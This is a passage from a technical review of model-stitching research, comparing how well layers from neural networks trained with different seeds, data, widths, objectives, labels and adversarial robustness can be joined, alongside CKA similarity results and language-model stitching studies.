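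Brown and colleagues took the ten copies that did best on the misleading pairs and the ten that did worst, and joined them in all combinations without a stitch layer. Early cuts caused almost no penalty on ordinary sentences. Once the source supplied more than three quarters of the layers, accuracy dropped significantly if one network used syntax and the other used shared words. Joining two networks of the same kind still caused almost no penalty. All the copies were about equally good at the task, so differences in ability don't explain the drop.

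The experiment is weaker evidence of incompatibility than a failed stitch would be, because it used no stitch layer and so can't show whether a linear map would have repaired the connection. The copies also had the same amount of training data, so the experiment concerns what networks learn from their data rather than how much they need. But it shows that two networks can be equally accurate on familiar inputs and still develop late features that don't fit together.

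### Sources trained for 40, 80 and 160 epochs

Bansal and colleagues tested training time in the same way, stitching sources from 40, 80 and 160 epochs into a receiver from epoch 80. Longer training improved the source's layers in ways the 80-epoch receiver could use, and the early layers reached their final quality sooner than the later ones. Raghu and colleagues had reported the same order of convergence in 2017, using a similarity measure based on correlations between activations.

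Compatibility was not guaranteed here either, because further training could have changed the network's activations so much that the 80-epoch late layers could not use the earlier ones. The paper treats the fact that this did not happen as a nontrivial finding about training.

How surprising this result is depends on whether the 40-, 80- and 160-epoch networks were snapshots of a single run, which the paper leaves unclear. The main text suggests that they were, but the appendix could also mean separate runs. If they were snapshots, the 160-epoch network came from training the receiver for longer, so their channels probably still correspond. Stitching them would then be a much easier test than stitching two networks with different seeds. The 80-epoch source would also be the receiver itself, so the stitch layer could reach a penalty of zero by passing the activations through unchanged.

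The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, also complicates the comparison. The standard schedule in the appendix runs for 64,000 steps, and the learning rate is cut to a fifth of its value after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000. Epoch 80 is the midpoint of training and epoch 160 the end, according to the appendix, so the receiver was taken at about the time of the first cut, while the 160-epoch source trained through both. Lower learning rates usually reduce the random jitter in a network's weights, so the 160-epoch source's layers may have been better mainly because they were less noisy versions of the receiver's. The 40-epoch source and the receiver don't differ in this way, since both trained at the full rate.

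The evidence that early layers converge first is strongest at cuts where an untrained source has a high penalty but the 40-epoch source does as well as the 160-epoch one.

### How much data each layer needs

Based on the data experiment, Bansal and colleagues propose that each layer has its own "sample complexity", meaning the number of training images it needs. One can write the idea as

> needed images at a cut = the smallest n for which a source trained on n images has a penalty close to zero at that cut

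By this measure, the first few layers need little data and the middle ones much more. But the source supplies all the layers up to the cut, so the measure applies to them as a group. If the penalty is near zero after layer 3 and high after layer 5, layer 4, layer 5 or both needed more data. If it is equally high after layers 5 and 8, layers 6 to 8 may have needed little data themselves but received poor input.

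The team first stitched a source trained on 5,000 images into a receiver trained on the full dataset, and early layers 0 and 1 had penalties close to zero. Testing the late layers requires the opposite arrangement, so they then used the full-data network as the source and the 5,000-image network as the receiver, and selected layers 8, 9 and 11 "similarly".

The penalty can't be the right measure in the second arrangement, because the source is much better than the receiver and the penalty at late cuts should be far below zero. The selection makes sense if the team instead compared the hybrid with the full-data network. A late layer then counts as needing little data if the hybrid stays about as accurate as that network. However, by Insulla and colleagues' argument, the final linear layer almost always passes such a test.

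The team then froze layers trained on only 5,000 images and trained the rest of the network on all the data. The network kept most of its accuracy, but the main text and the appendix differ on the details.

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers | First three and last three | 0, 1, 8, 9 and 11 |
| Number frozen | Six, "about half of the layers" | Five |
| Accuracy lost | Within 2% | About 3% |

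The difference between 2 and 3 points matters because, for a network with 5% error, losing 2 points of accuracy means 40% more mistakes and losing 3 means 60% more. "Half of the layers" may also not mean half of the weights. A ResNet-18 has ten parts (a first convolution, eight residual blocks and a final linear layer), so a numbering that reaches 11 must include something else as well.

Unlike a stitching test, the freezing experiment has no stitch layer to translate between the parts. The trainable middle layers had to learn to use the frozen early layers' output and to produce something that the frozen late layers could classify. Their success shows that layers trained on a tenth of the data don't prevent the rest from learning well. It is weaker evidence that the frozen layers learned what they needed from 5,000 images, because the middle layers were trained on all 50,000 and could have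 compensated.

Two further runs, neither described in the paper, would help to settle this. In the first, the early and late layers would be frozen without any training. If accuracy hardly changed, those layers would need almost no training data, and training them on 5,000 images would not explain the result. In the second, the middle layers would be trained on 5,000 images and frozen, and the outer layers would learn from the full dataset. If the layers differ as proposed, accuracy should fall much more than when the early and late layers are frozen.

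Bansal and colleagues suggest that the result could eventually speed up training. Their own procedure doesn't save any work, since they needed a network trained on the full dataset to find out which layers to freeze. They propose future research on predicting those layers in advance.

### The same networks under CKA

In the data experiment, CKA between the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images falls as low as 0, even though stitching shows that layers trained on more data are compatible with the weaker network and improve it.

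Both results can be right because CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose each network has two channels. One carries the same useful signal in both networks, with a standard deviation of 1. The other has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to anything in the other network. Linear CKA is then 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, although a stitch layer can recover the useful signal perfectly by ignoring the second channel. Networks trained on different amounts of data might differ in this way if much of their activity has little to do with the ten classes.

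(A linear CKA of exactly 0 would be another matter. It would mean that no channel of one network correlates with any channel of the other on the test images, and direct matching could then do no better than a constant output.)

Longer training affects CKA much less. In the appendix, the 80- and 160-epoch networks are similar under CKA, even though stitching shows that the later layers are better. The summary table in Bansal and colleagues puts data, time and width in a single column and describes all three as "far" under CKA, which contradicts the appendix result for training time. The high CKA score is consistent with the 160-epoch network being a refined version of the 80-epoch one, especially if both came from the same run.

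### Evidence since 2021

A search found no replications of the two experiments from 2025 and 2026, so the results still come from one architecture and one dataset of small images.

The evidence that this result replicates in language models is doubtful. According to the abstract on the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's web page for the paper by Brown and colleagues, "more is better" holds for language models too, and layers trained with more data can improve weaker models through stitching. But the October 2023 text of the paper has a different abstract and reports no stitching experiment that varies the amount of data. It compares models of different sizes using only CKA.

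*Represented but misread* provides newer evidence on further training by swapping layers between language models. The early layers were enough to carry the difference between a base model and its further-trained version into the other network. The change built up gradually, over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and layers 1 to 14 in OLMo 2. The paper notes that this doesn't prove those layers compute the difference.

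In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, the first few layers hardly depended on the amount of data and converged early. The two findings don't conflict directly, because the language models' further training used different data and goals, while the 2021 sources had more of the same training. CKA in the newer study also depends on where one measures it. Across the models' layers, it was between 0.97 and 0.999 for the activations that represent the text, but ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 at the position where the model forms its answer.

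The small ResNets are easy to stitch at early layers, but this may not carry over to large vision models either, since Mai and colleagues found that ordinary ways of training the stitch layer fail most severely at early layers.

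## Networks of different width and size

Bansal and colleagues also tested "more is better" by varying width, the number of channels per layer. Researchers usually state width as a multiplier. A standard ResNet-18 has 64 channels in its first layer, so a 0.25× version has 16 and a 2× version has 128.

In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues studied whether two equally wide networks are easier to stitch when both are wide. Bansal and colleagues studied that same year whether the direction of stitching matters when one network is wider than the other.

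### Pairs of equal width

Csiszárik and colleagues trained ResNet-20s at one to four times the standard width. The standard version has 16, 32 and 64 channels in its three groups of blocks, so the widest had 64, 128 and 256. They stitched networks of the same width at several cuts, with 10 runs per width, and trained the stitches as in their seed experiments. Relative accuracy was already very high at standard width and rose clearly as the networks got wider.

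The receivers also improved with width, from an average accuracy of 91.95% at 1× to 93.97%, 94.59% and 94.77% at 2×, 3× and 4×. Relative accuracy therefore makes the trend look slightly better than it is. A hybrid that keeps 99% of its receiver's accuracy makes 11% more mistakes than the receiver at 1× but 18% more at 4×, because the wider receiver makes fewer mistakes to begin with. Relative accuracy at 4× would have to be about 99.4% to keep the increase at 11%.

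One reason for the trend may be that the standard ResNet-20's first convolution has only 16 filters, too few to keep all 27 dimensions of the input patch. The 2× version has 32, which is enough. If this shortage is the main obstacle to stitching after that layer, most of the improvement there should come between 1× and 2× width.

The stitch layer also grows with width. From 1× to 4×, its matrix goes from 256 to 4,096 weights in the first group of blocks and from 4,096 to 65,536 in the last. A larger matrix can do more of the computation itself. Stitching from an untrained source network at each width would show how much more, but the paper doesn't report that control.

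*Mode Combinability* (2023) found a similar dependence on width using a stricter way of matching channels. It reordered the channels of one ResNet-20 to match another's and then mixed the two networks' weights. The mixtures had high accuracy and low loss only when the networks were wide enough. Width seems to matter less once networks are reasonably wide, since Bansal and colleagues found low penalties between seeds for ResNet-18s at half, standard and double width.

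### Pairs of unequal width

To stitch networks of different widths, Bansal and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at 0.25×, 1× and 2× width. The networks had the same depth, so each cut fell at the same layer in both. The stitch layer was the usual 1×1 convolution, with different numbers of input and output channels. Stitching early layers from a wider network into a narrower one improved the narrower network, "but not vice versa". The paper plots the penalties as curves and gives no values in the text, though it describes the early-layer penalty for the 0.25× and 2× pair as small.

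"Not vice versa" could mean that narrow sources don't improve wide receivers, or that they make wide receivers much worse. The first result would be unsurprising at late cuts if the wider network is more accurate. As in the data experiment, an improvement at middle cuts would be better evidence than one at late cuts.

The improved hybrid is also much bigger than the receiver. The number of weights in most convolutions grows with the square of the width, so a 2× layer has 64 times as many as a 0.25× layer. The experiment therefore shows that a narrow network's late layers can use a wide network's features, but not that a narrow network can improve without adding weights.

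Mai and colleagues' self-stitch control needs some adjustment here because a layer that turns 128 channels into 16 doesn't fit inside either network alone. The nearest equivalent is a 16×16 layer inserted into the narrow receiver. An untrained source network would be a more useful control, provided it is as wide as the trained one, since 128 random filters keep more of the image than 16 do. Bansal and colleagues report neither control for this experiment.

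CKA between the 0.25× and 2× networks was between 0.7 and 0.9. It was lowest in the early layers, where the stitching penalty was small. CKA is also symmetric, so it cannot show that a linear map works better in one direction than the other. Suppose a wide layer has 128 uncorrelated channels with equal variance, and a narrow layer has exact copies of 16 of them. Linear CKA is √(16/128), or about 0.35, in either direction. Yet a linear map from the wide layer can recover every narrow channel, while no linear map from the narrow layer can recover the other 112 wide channels.

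### The rank of the stitch layer

The example reflects a general limit. At each grid position, a stitch layer from a 16-channel source to a 128-channel receiver computes

> z = Sx + b

where x holds the source's 16 values, S is a 128×16 matrix and b is a constant vector. The rank of S, the number of independent directions in its output, is at most 16. The receiver normally gets activations that can vary in 128 directions, but now they vary only within a 16-dimensional slice of that space. Its next convolution, with weights W, computes WSx + Wb, so apart from effects at the image border it acts like a convolution with only 16 input channels. Later nonlinearities can spread the activations into more dimensions, but they can't restore information that the source dropped.

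This sets a minimum on the error of direct matching. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ₁₂₈ be the variances of the receiver's own activations along their principal directions, in descending order. However good the source is, the mean squared error of the match satisfies

> ε ≥ λ₁₇ + λ₁₈ + … + λ₁₂₈

From wide to narrow, S is a 16×128 matrix, and the narrow receiver can get activations that vary in all 16 of its usual directions. The stitch layer only has to find 16 useful combinations of the wide source's 128 channels. If each of the narrow network's features is a linear combination of the wide network's features, the match is perfect.

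In both directions, the stitch layer has 2,048 weights and a rank of at most 16. Because of this rank limit, stitching from a wide source to a narrow receiver discards up to 112 dimensions that the receiver never had, while stitching from narrow to wide leaves out up to 112 dimensions that the wide receiver's late layers may use.

A large ε doesn't show whether these directions are used. The clearest case of unused directions is a cut after the last residual block. The final linear layer computes ten class scores, so at most ten directions of its input matter. A 0.25× ResNet-18 has 128 channels there, so rank is no obstacle, and any penalty at that cut must come from the quality of the source's features.

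A 16-channel layer may still hold enough information about the image as a whole. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, the first group of blocks works on a 32×32 grid, so 16 channels give 16,384 numbers, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The limit applies to each grid position separately, and the receiver's 3×3 convolutions can still combine information from neighbouring positions.

Csiszárik and colleagues tested low-rank stitching between networks of equal width. They restricted the stitch layers of Tiny-10 to rank 4, 8 or 16 by writing each matrix as the product of two thin ones. At the same rank, task loss matching clearly beat direct matching, and ResNet-20 gave similar results. Direct matching uses its limited rank to fit the directions in which the receiver's activations vary most, which are not always the ones that matter most for the late layers.

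In that experiment, however, the stitch layer was trained to pick out the best few directions from everything a full-width source had computed. In a narrow source, the source's own training has already selected the directions to suit its own late layers. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) illustrates what such a selection can leave out. It trained fully connected networks to estimate how far a handwritten digit had shifted within its image. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons to 20 layers of 250, with about the same total number of weights, and all did about equally well. When only the last layer was trained to identify the digit, the wider networks did much better. Performance rose quickly with width up to 784, the number of input dimensions, and more slowly after that.

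The networks also differed in depth, so width may not explain the whole difference. But the result shows that networks with equal accuracy on one task can have features that differ greatly in how useful they are for other tasks. In a stitched network the task stays the same, so the risk is narrower, namely that the receiver may rely on a feature that the source lacks.

Two further experiments could separate the effect of rank from that of the source network's quality. The first would stitch two 2× networks through a rank-16 layer. If the penalty stayed near zero, rank alone would not explain why a 16-channel source does badly. The second would train the wide network on few enough images that its test error matched the narrow network's. Accuracy could then not explain any remaining difference between the two stitching directions.

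### Small and large vision transformers

*Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023), a paper on efficient image classifiers, seems at first to contradict the 2021 result. Pan, Cai and Zhuang joined transformers of three sizes from the DeiT family (DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and DeiT-B, from smallest to largest). On ImageNet, hybrids with a small source and a large receiver generally did better than the reverse, and their accuracy changed more smoothly from cut to cut. Pan, Cai and Zhuang suggest that going from wide to narrow loses information and makes training harder.

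Bansal and colleagues asked whether a hybrid beats its own receiver, whereas Pan and colleagues wanted the most accurate hybrid for a given amount of computation. By the second standard, a stitch layer that discards information from a wide source wastes the computation that produced it, even if the hybrid still beats the narrow receiver.

Pan and colleagues also trained all the weights of the hybrids, not just the stitch layers, with help from a separate teacher network. This meant the receiver could adapt to its new input. When they trained only the stitch layers, some of the hybrids did well but others did not. The following results come from the full training, so the shortfalls are not stitching penalties in the strict sense. They are measured against the receiver after the same joint training, when DeiT-S scored 79.5% and DeiT-B 81.9%.

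| Early blocks | Late blocks | Accuracy | Shortfall from the receiver (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 from DeiT-Ti | 9 from DeiT-S | 78.2% | 1.3 |
| 6 from DeiT-Ti | 6 from DeiT-S | 76.5% | 3.0 |
| 9 from DeiT-Ti | 3 from DeiT-S | 72.6% | 6.9 |
| 3 from DeiT-S | 9 from DeiT-B | 82.0% | −0.1 |
| 6 from DeiT-S | 6 from DeiT-B | 81.5% | 0.4 |
| 9 from DeiT-S | 3 from DeiT-B | 80.0% | 1.9 |

Every hybrid beat its source, but only one beat its receiver, and its 0.1-point lead is within chance on 50,000 test images. The shortfall relative to the receiver grew as the small network supplied more of the blocks.

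Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, kept the small-to-large direction and treated the receiver's accuracy as the most a hybrid can achieve. That assumption is reasonable when the receiver is the better network, but the negative penalties from 2021 show that it doesn't hold in general. They also found that a smaller gap in size doesn't guarantee a better hybrid. In the Swin family of transformers, joining the smallest model directly to the largest gave up to 0.9 points more accuracy for the same computation than going through the middle one. In the DeiT family, joining neighbouring sizes worked better. Part of the reason may be that Swin's smallest and middle models differ only in depth, so the middle one is no closer to the largest in width.

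### Small and large language models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched three pairs of frozen language models in both directions. Each pair had a small and a large model from the same family (Pythia, GPT-2 or Gemma 2). They picked a layer of the small model and matched it with the layer of the large model whose activations correlated best with it. They then fitted one affine stitch layer in each direction on 180,000 text samples and tested them on another 1,000.

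The table gives the average next-token loss, which is the cross-entropy of the model's predictions for the next piece of text. The number after each model's name is the layer where it is cut.

| Small model, large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small source, large receiver | Penalty | Large source, small receiver | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M (3), 160M (4) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | +0.85 | 4.21 | +0.61 |
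| GPT-2 small (6), medium (10) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | +0.31 | 3.35 | +0.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B (20), 9B (33) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | +0.92 | 2.73 | +0.21 |

The penalty is lower with the large model as the source in all three pairs, as one would expect from the image classifiers. But for GPT-2 the difference is only 0.03, and for both GPT-2 and Pythia the hybrid with the small source has the lower loss. Its penalty is higher only because its receiver had a lower loss to start with. Gemma is the only pair in which the large source gives both the lower penalty and the lower loss.

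All six hybrids are worse than both of the models they come from, so the negative penalties of the 2021 experiment don't recur. Chen and colleagues describe the hybrids' predictions as close to those of the original models, which is generous for the pairs with larger penalties. A penalty of 0.21 multiplies perplexity by about 1.2, but one of 0.92 multiplies it by about 2.5.

The way they fitted the maps may account for much of this. They used a form of direct matching, with an extra loss term that pushes the two maps to be inverses of each other, because training on next-token loss would have taken more compute. Direct matching also did clearly worse than task loss matching in the 2021 seed experiments. They tested one cut per pair and trained no stitch layer on the task, so a large language model's early layers might still improve a small model.

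The same study includes a test of the rank argument. Chen and colleagues mapped the large model's activations down to the small model's width and back up, then let the large model finish the computation. For Pythia, the activations go from 768 dimensions to 512 and back. The large model then gets an input of limited rank, as it does from a small source model, but the information comes from its own early layers.

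| Large model | Penalty after going down and back up | Penalty with the small model as source |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | +0.15 | +0.85 |
| GPT-2 medium | +0.04 | +0.31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.30 | +0.92 |

Limiting the rank therefore accounts for at most about a third of the penalty for Gemma and less than a fifth for the other two. These are upper bounds because a better map of the same rank could lower the middle column further. Most of the loss with a small source must have another cause, such as features that the small model lacks or stores in a form that an affine map can't convert. The small models lost less than 1% when their activations were mapped up to the large model's width and back.

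Chen and colleagues transferred sparse autoencoders from the small models to the large ones to see which features survived. The share of variance that the autoencoders did not reconstruct rose from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia, from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2 and from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma. The researchers give rank as a partial explanation, since a transferred autoencoder can only read and write within a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model's width. In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use much of their extra width for increasingly specific meanings.

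Newer work on language models of different sizes doesn't settle whether a larger source can improve a smaller receiver. Sanyal and colleagues joined the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B to the late layers of the 3B version and trained the hybrids for 10 epochs. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a hybrid with 2.6 billion parameters scored 0.645 for word overlap with reference answers, and one with 1.4 billion scored 0.593. The researchers report no score for the 3B model alone, so one can't calculate a penalty, and they didn't test the larger model as the source.

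*VERS* (2026) fitted affine maps between Qwen3 models of different sizes and used them to connect the 8B and 30B models to a tool trained on the 1.7B model. The tool describes an activation in words and rebuilds it from the description. The rebuilt activations captured 63% of the variance in the 1.7B model, but only 33 to 39% in the 8B and 30B models. A single direction transferred more reliably. Adding it to the activations shortened the models' reasoning at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters.

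A search found no repetition from 2025 or 2026 of either 2021 width experiment with frozen image classifiers.

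## Supervised, self-supervised and differently labelled training on the same images

The image classifiers compared so far learned from correct labels and differed in seed, amount of data, training time or width. Networks can also be trained on the same images for a different objective. Bansal and colleagues predicted, under the heading "all roads lead to Rome", that such networks would still be compatible. They tested this in 2021 by training networks without labels, with the labels merged into two groups, and with some or all of the labels replaced at random.

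### Training without labels

Supervised training adjusts a network's weights so that its output for each image moves closer to that image's label. Self-supervised training uses only the images, usually with two altered versions of each one that differ, for example, in crop and color. SimCLR adjusts the weights so that two versions of the same image have similar activations and versions of different images have dissimilar ones. SwAV sorts images into clusters during training and predicts the cluster of one version from the other. DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself that processes a different version of the image.

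A self-supervised network can't classify images until its activations are mapped to labels. Fine-tuning, the usual method, continues to train all the weights on labelled images. Bansal and colleagues instead froze the networks and added only a linear classifier, so every layer except the last had learned without labels. If they had fine-tuned the source network, a low penalty might only have meant that training on labels had made its layers more like those of a supervised network.

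When the self-supervised network is the source, the linear classifier determines only the source's own accuracy, and so where the penalty curve ends, because the hybrid doesn't include it.

Labels still affect the hybrid through the stitch layer. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels after its last block, so a stitch layer there has about 4.2 million weights, all trained on labelled images. But the random-source control on ImageNet shows that training these weights on labels isn't enough for a low penalty at late cuts.

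### Three self-supervised sources on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment used a supervised ResNet-50 as the receiver and ResNet-50s trained with SimCLR, SwAV and DINO as sources. All three sources could be stitched at every cut tested, and the paper's summary table lists the error as "up to 5%". For a receiver that gets about 25% of images wrong, a 5-point penalty means a fifth more mistakes.

Some of that penalty reflects the accuracy of the source networks. Bansal and colleagues report that the networks are 75% accurate, plus or minus one point, except for SimCLR, which is 68.8% accurate. At the end of the curve, where the hybrid is just the source, the penalty should therefore be between 5.2 and 7.2 points for SimCLR and between −2 and +2 points for SwAV and DINO.

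The SimCLR range lies entirely above the stated maximum of 5. The table's results are captioned as qualitative, so it may leave out the end of the curve or round its values. The trained stitch layer and the receiver's last layers may also classify SimCLR's features better than SimCLR's own linear classifier does. In any case, the accuracy gap could account for the whole late-cut penalty with SimCLR. With SwAV or DINO it could account for at most 2 points, so a 5-point penalty would need another explanation. The text doesn't include the source or the cut that produced the maximum.

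At middle cuts, the gap between the finished networks is a poor baseline because the hybrid omits much of the source network's processing. A second supervised ResNet-50, trained with a different seed and stitched at the same cuts, would be a better baseline. The paper uses only one supervised network on ImageNet, so it can't separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of training two networks separately.

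The networks also came from public collections, so their training may have differed in length and image augmentation as well as in the use of labels. Such differences would make the low penalties more impressive, but they would also make it harder to attribute any remaining penalty to self-supervision.

Earlier evidence also suggested that labels change networks less than one might expect. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that supervised and self-supervised networks make similar errors and rely on texture and shape to a similar degree.

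### SimCLR and supervised networks on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Bansal and colleagues stitched a SimCLR ResNet-18 and a supervised one in both directions. They compared the penalty with that for two supervised networks that differed only in their seed, a baseline the ImageNet experiment lacks. The penalty was at most 3 points, in the same range as for the two supervised seeds, so changing the training objective added little or nothing to the usual penalty for stitching two separately trained networks on this dataset.

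The penalty was also low when a supervised network was the source and a SimCLR network supplied the late layers. This indicates that the late SimCLR layers don't need any extra information that SimCLR's early layers may keep, at least for naming the ten classes. Testing only the other direction could not have shown this, because a SimCLR network that kept more information than a supervised one would work well as a source even if its own late layers needed the extra information.

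CKA between the same two networks varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, and by this measure they were less similar than two supervised networks trained from different seeds. The low values are compatible with the low penalties because training requires SimCLR to keep information that a supervised network can drop. SimCLR has to distinguish two photographs of different cats, while a supervised network only has to classify both as cats.

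An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose both networks have the same nine uncorrelated directions of activity that separate the ten classes, each with a variance of 1. The SimCLR network also has 64 directions that distinguish images within a class, again uncorrelated and with a variance of 1. Then

> CKA = √(9 / (9 + 64)) ≈ 0.35

A stitch layer from SimCLR to the supervised network can discard SimCLR's 64 extra directions. A stitch layer going the other way can't supply them, but a linear classifier that only predicts the class doesn't need them, so both penalties could be zero at a late cut.

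Bansal and colleagues call the differences that CKA detects superficial because they lie in directions irrelevant to classification. However, recognizing individual photographs would require the 64 directions, and the supervised source would fail at that task.

Athanasiadis and colleagues have since repeated the stitch from SimCLR to a supervised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained three SimCLR sources themselves for 200 epochs, as long as the supervised receiver, and then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features. Ordinary stitching in the deep layers again gave high agreement with the receiver's predictions, but it also did so for a source that relied on different visual cues.

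However, in their stricter test, which trains the stitch layer on artificial images that the source can't distinguish from real ones, agreement fell more sharply with depth for SimCLR sources than for supervised sources with a different seed.

Color may be part of the reason. The SimCLR training randomly changed the colors of images and turned some grey, but the supervised training did not. A network trained with these changes learns to ignore some differences in color, so an artificial image can have the wrong colors and still produce the right SimCLR activations. A supervised receiver that uses color would respond differently to that image. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but training a supervised source with the same color changes would test it.

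These networks all learned from the same images, but the models that Mai and colleagues studied, such as CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, differ in their training data as well as their objectives.

### Coarse and random labels

Bansal and colleagues also trained supervised sources on less informative labels. Every source was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images, and the receiver was a ResNet-18 trained on the correct ten classes. One source learned only to separate animals from objects. Three others trained with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels replaced at random.

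The first half of the source networks' layers worked about as well as the receiver's own in every case except 100% random labels. The later layers diverged from the receiver's. The paper interprets this as evidence that early layers learn general features, such as curve detectors, that are useful for many tasks.

If the random labels for the 50% source come evenly from all ten classes, a tenth of the replacements are correct by chance. About 55% of the cat images then still have the label "cat", and about 5% have each wrong label. The correct label is still by far the most common one for every kind of image, so the network can learn it, which helps explain the source's success. With 100% random labels, all ten are equally common, and the network can reduce its training loss only by memorizing individual images.

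The 100% source is also a more closely matched control than an untrained network. It had the same architecture, images and number of gradient steps as the other noisy-label sources, but it did worse in the first half of the network. Training on images is therefore not enough to produce compatible early layers, and the training objective also has to reward suitable features.

That goal doesn't have to involve labels, since the SimCLR networks were trained without them and could be stitched with a small penalty. Random labels are probably worse than no labels because they require the network to give the same answer for some cats and some trucks, and different answers for cats that look alike. Features that describe what is in the picture are little help in learning such labels.

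CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and four kinds of object. (The paper's list of the two groups leaves out birds, presumably by mistake.) If the source trained to tell animals from objects kept only that distinction, the best possible hybrid would guess one animal class for every animal and one object class for every object, and it would be right 20% of the time. An error well below 80% at a late cut would therefore show that the source had kept distinctions its labels didn't require. The paper plots these errors as curves without giving values, but it cites earlier work by Nakkiran and Bansal, who found that networks can be sensitive to aspects of the images that the labels don't encode.

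Late layers trained on different labels may diverge because they lack information about the ten classes, or because they hold it in a form that the receiver can't use. A linear probe on the source at each cut would help to distinguish these explanations. If the probe did well and the hybrid badly, the information would be present but incompatible. Bansal and colleagues don't report such a probe. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the coarse-label and noisy-label experiments.

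### Robust and ordinary networks on clean images

Adversarial training changes the images instead of the labels. At each step, an attack searches for a small change to the image that makes the network's loss as large as possible, and the network then trains on the altered image with its correct label. For one image x, the goal is to minimize

> (1 − α) · L(x) + α · max over δ of L(x + δ)

where L is the loss and δ is the change. On CIFAR-10, δ can typically alter each color value by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. The number α sets the weight of the attacked images. A network trained this way is called robust. It has a clean accuracy, measured on unaltered test images, and an accuracy under attack, measured on images altered to fool that particular network.

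Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched ResNet-18s of both kinds in both directions at each of their eight residual blocks. These were three of the networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7% | 0% |
| Robust A | 84.6% | 56.7% |
| Robust B | 80.2% | 52.1% |

They first trained the stitch layers on clean images. When they joined the ordinary network and a robust one, the hybrid's clean accuracy fell between theirs, whichever network supplied the early layers. For the ordinary network and robust A, the penalty is therefore between −6.1 and 0 points when the ordinary network is the source, and between 0 and +6.1 when robust A is. Neither direction fails, and the sign differs because the ordinary network is more accurate on clean images.

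With robust A as the source and robust B as the receiver, some hybrids had higher clean accuracy than either network, so their penalties must have been below −4.3 points. By itself, this would look like strong evidence that A's layers improve B.

The self-stitch control suggests that the stitch layer itself could have caused the negative penalties. When Balogh and Jelasity inserted a stitch layer into a single robust network and trained it on clean images, clean accuracy rose at almost every cut, while accuracy under attack could drop considerably. Robust networks give up some clean accuracy to resist attacks, and one affine layer can partly reverse that tradeoff. The negative penalties therefore don't establish that robust A's layers are better. The same caution applies to the ordinary source with a robust receiver, because the stitch layer alone could have improved that receiver.

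### The same networks under attack

Stitch layers trained on clean images can also destroy robustness even when the networks are compatible. With two robust networks, accuracy under attack disappeared when the cut was in the first half of the network, and much the same happened when Balogh and Jelasity stitched a robust network to itself. A fair test requires training the stitch layer on attacked images too, so they repeated the experiment with this adversarial training.

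The table summarizes accuracy under attack when half the weight was on attacked images (α = 0.5).

| Source | Receiver | Early cuts | Late cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | High | High |
| Ordinary | Robust | Partial at the first few | Lost |
| Robust | Ordinary | No meaningful robustness | High at the last few |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | No meaningful robustness | Close to zero |

Two robust networks are compatible on both measures. For mixed pairs, the two stitching directions show opposite patterns, the clearest asymmetry in these experiments.

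Part of the asymmetry comes from the fixed ends of the curves. As more layers come from the source, accuracy under attack must fall from 57% to zero if the source is ordinary and the receiver is robust A, and rise from zero to 57% if the roles are exchanged. Between these endpoints, the experiment shows that robustness vanishes soon after the first few ordinary layers replace robust ones, but with a robust source it remains even when the last few layers come from the ordinary network.

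A simple bound suggests why. Suppose an attack can move the stitched activations at the cut by at most d, and the receiver's remaining layers stretch distances by at most a factor of κ, as before. The hybrid's output then moves by at most κd. With a robust source and a late cut, d is small and few ordinary layers remain to amplify the change. At an early cut, almost the whole ordinary network remains, so κ is large. With an ordinary source, d may be small at an early cut but is large at a late one. Balogh and Jelasity cite a CKA study by Cianfarani and colleagues that fits this account. In that study, attacked and clean images had similar activations in the early layers, even in ordinary networks.

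Balogh and Jelasity propose a different explanation for the late cuts. In both kinds of network, the late activations form clusters by class, so the stitch layer only has to map one set of ten clusters to another. To test this, they stitched networks trained on CIFAR-10 to a network trained on photographs of house numbers, which also has ten classes. When they trained the stitch layer on the source's images, the last few layers were again interchangeable. This supports the clustering explanation. It also shows that a low penalty at a late cut is weak evidence of shared features, because layers that learned to recognize digits can sort animals and vehicles if the source has already separated them.

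The late ordinary layers also preserved more than class information. A picture reconstructed from a robust network's final features resembles the original image, which isn't the case for ordinary networks. Reconstructions from a hybrid with six robust blocks followed by two ordinary ones also resembled the originals, perhaps more closely than those from the complete robust network.

Training the stitch layer only on attacked images (α = 1) made the difficult pairs look slightly robust because, at many cuts, the hybrid put most images in a single class. An attack can't easily change that prediction, which is correct for a tenth of CIFAR-10 images. An accuracy of 10% under attack is therefore not evidence of compatibility.

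The main patterns also appeared in three other architectures and on three other image datasets, though each experiment was run only once. Two robust WideResNets stitched together kept more of their robustness than other pairs when the stitch layer was trained on clean images.

### Are robust networks more alike?

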